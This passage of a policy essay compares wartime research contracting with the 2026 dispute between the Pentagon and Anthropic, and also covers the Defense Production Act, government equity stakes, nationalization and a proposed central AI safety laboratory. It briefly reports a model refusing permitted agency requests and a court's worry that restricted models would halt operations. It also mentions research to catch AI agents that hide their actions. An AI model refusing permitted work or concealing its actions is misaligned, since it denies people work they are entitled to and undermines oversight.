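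Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who ordinarily cannot get a security clearance. A lab might have to keep some of its best people off a classified project or wait for the government to make exceptions. The atomic project faced a similar problem, yet European refugees did some of its most important work.

### Secrecy and the lack of an end date

AI labs have commercial reasons to guard their models' weights, so some secrecy would disrupt them less than it disrupted universities in 1940. But a theft could do more harm, because a thief with a model's weights needs only computers to run the model, whereas an enemy who recovered a proximity fuze would still have needed factories to copy it. IFP, a policy institute, recommends that federally funded research centers agree on ways to protect weights and test them in a government facility.

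Secrecy is harder to maintain within an AI lab than it was for the wartime contractors. Security clearances would separate people who normally share code and experimental results, and each group might repeat mistakes the other had already fixed. OSRD had this trouble between its divisions, even though many of its contractors worked on only one problem. A lab would have to keep the groups separate while both used the same underlying model and computers.

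The government need not wait for a declared war to start. NDRC began well before Pearl Harbor, though the war in Europe already made its work urgent. Deciding when special terms should end is harder. OSRD's contractors could expect to return to their own work after the war, but competition with China, which SCSP calls a "peer competitor," has no such endpoint.

A lab that lent its researchers for an indefinite emergency could lose customers to competitors that did not. Gross and Sampat note that companies doing crisis research need an assured return, while governments want to prevent profiteering, and that patriotism can reduce this conflict. Without a war, the contract would have to spell out more of the bargain. It could end the lab's special obligations on a set date unless both sides agreed to renew them. This would protect the lab, but it would also let the lab leave while the government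 still depended on its model.

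## Contracts, equity stakes or takeover for AI labs

In early 2026, the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic while relying on the company's model for classified work, and officials threatened to compel the company to cooperate. By June, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both talking about partial public ownership of the leading labs.

### The Defense Department's contracts

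The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed the department to spend up to $800 million in total but did not commit it to spending that much. CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. It called its approach "commercial-first" because it was adapting products the labs already sold. The work was therefore closer to the later stages of wartime radar, when companies turned working sets into equipment the services could use, than to OSRD's early contracts for studies.

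The terms are only partly public. Many of the documents Biddle describes are heavily redacted, and by September 2026 the government had released only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the other labs accepted the same terms for their most sensitive work.

The department now uses several labs at once. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and xAI's models joined Google's on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, on August 31. The department's research chief, Emil Michael, said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading lab might change every month. Merle Tuve had similarly avoided relying on a single tube maker for the proximity fuze.

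*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which reports Michael's remarks, also includes a less flattering comment from an unnamed official. The official claimed to be able to do in 20 minutes at home, with Anthropic's model, work that took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that buying good models is not enough. The Radiation Laboratory had the same problem when commanders on Saipan left its radar in crates.

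### The break with Anthropic

The best account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but most of the facts she set out were undisputed.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in place.

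In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

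On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for a supplier whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

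When companies rejected a standard clause, NDRC had negotiated a better one, because it needed those companies and had no means of punishing them. Hegseth had other suppliers and could threaten Anthropic's sales to other customers. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, but the company expected the full ban to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The government therefore has more power over a rich lab than its research budget suggests, because it can threaten the lab's other business.

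The department's best argument was that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. No wartime radio company told the Navy where it could use the company's radar. Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its limits, which would have been unworkable in combat.

But Anthropic could not have enforced the limits. It could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The limits were only promises in a contract, so they could not have stopped an operation halfway through and gave Anthropic little assurance that the department would obey them.

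Even when a contract allows a request, a model's training can make it refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A contract could deal with this risk by letting the department test each model for unwanted refusals before using it, as the department already did with Claude.

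### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On August 27 Lin struck down the designation under the first law, along with Hegseth's order to contractors, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence included an email in which Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal, two days after Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

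The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict," and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that overly restricted models would shut down and cause operations to fail.

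On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from defense contracts but cannot make its suppliers give up unrelated business with the company. The status of the original agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers told Lin that it had not yet terminated any. Replacing the lab was possible but slow. By September 10, more than six months after the ban, the department had moved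 about 90 percent of its classified work to other models.

OSRD's experience suggests that the government should let labs refuse its terms without further punishment. Refusals led NDRC to improve its patent clause. If a lab risks losing its other customers by objecting, it may sign terms it dislikes or avoid classified work, and officials will find it harder to learn which terms work.

### The Genesis Mission

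In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which combines the supercomputers and scientific data of the Energy Department's national laboratories and applies AI to research problems in fields such as energy and materials. The next month the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda describe how the two sides hope to work together but normally don't commit either side to spend money. The order also called for clear rules on who would own the results, including discoveries from experiments that AI directs.

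Tooze (2026) notes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project") that the White House has compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The two share some institutions, such as Los Alamos, now a national laboratory that the government still owns and hires a contractor to run. But the Genesis Mission uses AI for science and does not put the government in charge of developing the leading models.

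The National Bureau of Standards' wartime work on fuzes is a closer comparison. It shows that a government laboratory can work well with industry if it has money and an urgent task. A memorandum without funding provides neither, so the outcome depends largely on the contracts that follow.

The Genesis Mission did not protect Anthropic from its dispute with another department. About ten weeks after the December announcement, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency ordered the company to stop work because of Trump's ban. OSRD's contractors dealt with a single agency, so a dispute with the Army over one project was unlikely to end their work on another.

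### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The act lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other orders. It also lets the government finance new production and collect information from industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used this last power to make labs report on the training and testing of their largest models. Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025.

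The Defense Production Act is similar to Section 9 of the 1940 draft law, which gave Roosevelt power over manufacturers, but the government's authority to requisition property under the act lapsed in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods the armed forces need. It is uncertain whether that law would cover an AI lab, because Congress wrote it for factories and mines.

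Suppose the department had ordered Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. It might have wanted either of two things:

- The existing model without the two restrictions. Anthropic would not have had to build anything, because the restrictions existed only in the contract. But the main regulations under the act let a company reject a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.
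- A new model with fewer refusals. Anthropic's researchers would have had to train it, and the company could have argued that the regulations also let it reject an order for something it does not supply. Even if it lost in court, the government would have needed the researchers to do the job well.

No court has settled these questions, because Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic instead. Lin observed that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

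The wartime record offers little support for forcing labs to do research, since Roosevelt nearly always seized plants over labor disputes. The Defense Production Act would probably work best for things a lab or its suppliers already sell in standard form, such as computing time. For example, the government could move an urgent cyberdefense project to the front of the line at a data center.

### Equity stakes

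On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) traces the idea to OpenAI, which had proposed donating shares to a "Public Wealth Fund." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025. An unnamed source said Anthropic was not in talks about a stake.

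In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, quotes an estimate that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The government had already taken stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in US Steel.

Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Half of OpenAI would have been worth $426 billion at the March valuation, roughly 47 times OSRD's total spending in 2022 dollars. The government might not have to pay this amount. Tech Times describes the plan as a 50 percent stake plus a 50 percent tax on the companies' stock, and if the companies paid the tax in shares, the government could acquire its stake that way.

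OSRD never took shares in its contractors. The nearest wartime precedent for government ownership is the Defense Plant Corporation, but the government owned the corporation's factories because it had paid for them. A gift of OpenAI shares would make the government part owner of a business that it also regulates and buys from.

A 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would create a larger conflict of interest than the one OSRD tolerated among its advisers. If a regulatory decision raised OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the stake would gain $426 million, more than twice the ceiling of the company's 2025 agreement with the Defense Department. Officials choosing between OpenAI and a lab the government had no stake in would have a reason to prefer OpenAI.

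A stake also does not guarantee control. Five percent of the ordinary votes would rarely decide anything, while a single special share with a veto over important decisions could give the government a great deal of power. Control therefore depends less on the percentage in these proposals than on the rights attached to the shares. If the purpose is only to share AI's profits with the public, non-voting shares would do that with less political interference.

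### Arguments over nationalization

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that its owners are too untrustworthy to control it. He points to a bill Anthropic drafted that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman unfairly treats these thresholds as permission to do any lesser harm, but a rule for blocking a model's release does not make smaller harms legal. He is reasonably concerned, though, about how much the public must trust a few executives, some of whose own employees think AI might kill everyone.

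The best precedent for Ackerman's position is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but no company had a plutonium business when it passed. Nationalizing AI labs would mean acquiring companies with many shareholders and customers, then persuading the staff to stay.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalization and ownership as "hard" nationalization, and he objects to both because officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers to address AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulations.

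OSRD is a partial counterexample to Thierer's argument. Its officials chose companies and technical approaches throughout the war, often very well. But they could pay for several approaches at once and drop the failures, and they did not own the companies. The argument is therefore stronger against a single public owner of the labs than against government direction of research.

On October 4, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force." It will report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

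Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Emil Michael as a member of the group, and Hegseth is also a member. Both men were central to the dispute with Anthropic, so the labs may doubt that the group's advice on contract terms will be impartial. NDRC also included officers, but most of its other members were scientists and engineers, and it had its own money for research.

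### A Radiation Laboratory for AI safety

Private labs have good reasons to pay for more capable models, but less reason to pay for safety research that helps everyone. Suppose a method for catching AI agents that hide their actions would cost $300 million to develop and be worth $100 million to each of four labs. No lab would pay for it alone, although the four together would gain a net $100 million. Defenses against the theft of model weights and ways to verify what a foreign data center is training might have the same problem.

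A central laboratory like the one at MIT could do this work. The government would pay for the research, a university or nonprofit would host the laboratory, and the staff would come from several labs and universities. The short form of OSRD's patent clause would suit the results, because the government could then license them to every lab.

The laboratory would also need access to the leading models, since a safety method that works on an old model may fail on a new one. The labs might allow this in a secure government facility but would worry about competitors' employees working there. OSRD's penicillin program had to arrange similar sharing among competing drug companies. The Defense Production Act could help, because it gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under government-approved agreements.

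Staff would be expensive. The Radiation Laboratory cost about $100 million over five years, or roughly $340 million a year in 2022 dollars. That budget would pay for 340 researchers at $1 million each, with nothing left for computing, whereas the laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers at its peak. Using the Energy Department's supercomputers could reduce the cost, as could borrowing staff from AI labs for a year at a time. The loans would also help the labs learn the new methods, as they helped radio companies learn microwave radar.

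The hardest problem would be getting AI labs to use the results. The Army and Navy wanted radar and bought it in huge quantities, but a lab might ignore a safety method that made its products slower or more expensive. The government could create demand by requiring the method in the models it buys, much as the Navy relied on the proximity fuze laboratory's inspections before sending fuzes to the fleet.

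Existing proposals only partly match this idea. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* suggests that the Army could build and protect secure sites for AI scientists, but for military innovation rather than safety. IFP comes closer by recommending that federally funded research centers test ways to protect model weights. The government could also expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models within NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. A central laboratory would best suit problems that require people from several labs to work together for years, while NIST could handle standard tests.

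### Conditions that favor government command

Gibbons cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." She thinks such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds them useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company.

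The Manhattan Project helps show when a government stops relying on ordinary contracts. Several conditions pushed the project toward government ownership and Army command, and only some of them hold for AI.

| Condition | Atomic project, 1942 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No company could already make the product | Yes | No, several labs make advanced models |
| Only the government would buy it | Yes | No, though a lab may restrict sales of a dangerous model |
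| Companies would not risk their own money on the plants | Yes | No, companies and investors pay for most data centers |
| The project needed government help to get scarce supplies | Yes | Partly, especially for electricity |
| The work had to be secret | Yes | Partly, for model weights and military uses |
| Private control seemed too dangerous | Mainly after the war | Yes, to a growing number of critics |

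The first three conditions were the main reasons the government paid for the atomic plants and owned them. None of them holds for AI at present, so the atomic case gives the government little reason to take over the labs just to obtain good models, which it can buy. If investors stopped paying for data centers and the government had to pay instead, it would have a much stronger claim to own the ones it paid for.

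AI could also come closer to the atomic case if the most advanced models became too dangerous to sell widely. The government might then become their main customer, and private investors would have less reason to fund them. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release, and Thierer writes that this revived talk of nationalization. But it did not lead to government control. Anthropic briefed federal agencies on Mythos and gave government partners access to it, even while it was suing the Defense Department.

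Fear of private control led Congress to create a government monopoly on atomic energy in 1946. It could lead to a similar monopoly on AI, but that would be harder to enforce. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) argues that governments have already lost the chance to monopolize AI's development. Companies in China and elsewhere have published the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and an American takeover of AI labs would not recall those copies.

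This reasoning rests mainly on one case. The conditions all applied to the atomic project at once, so nobody can tell which would have been enough alone. In 1917, the Navy took over private radio stations even though none of the first three conditions applied. In the synthetic rubber program, by contrast, the government paid for nearly all the plants but let companies run them and later sold them. The conditions can therefore indicate when pressure for government control is likely to grow, but not what a particular president will do.

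The inference is weaker still because Roosevelt was fighting a total war. His government bought a large share of everything the country produced, and presidents have had less freedom in smaller wars. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. The appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation deferred more to the executive branch, but it was deciding whether the military could refuse to buy from a company under a law Congress had passed. Its ruling gives little reason to think that courts would let a president take over a company without such a law.
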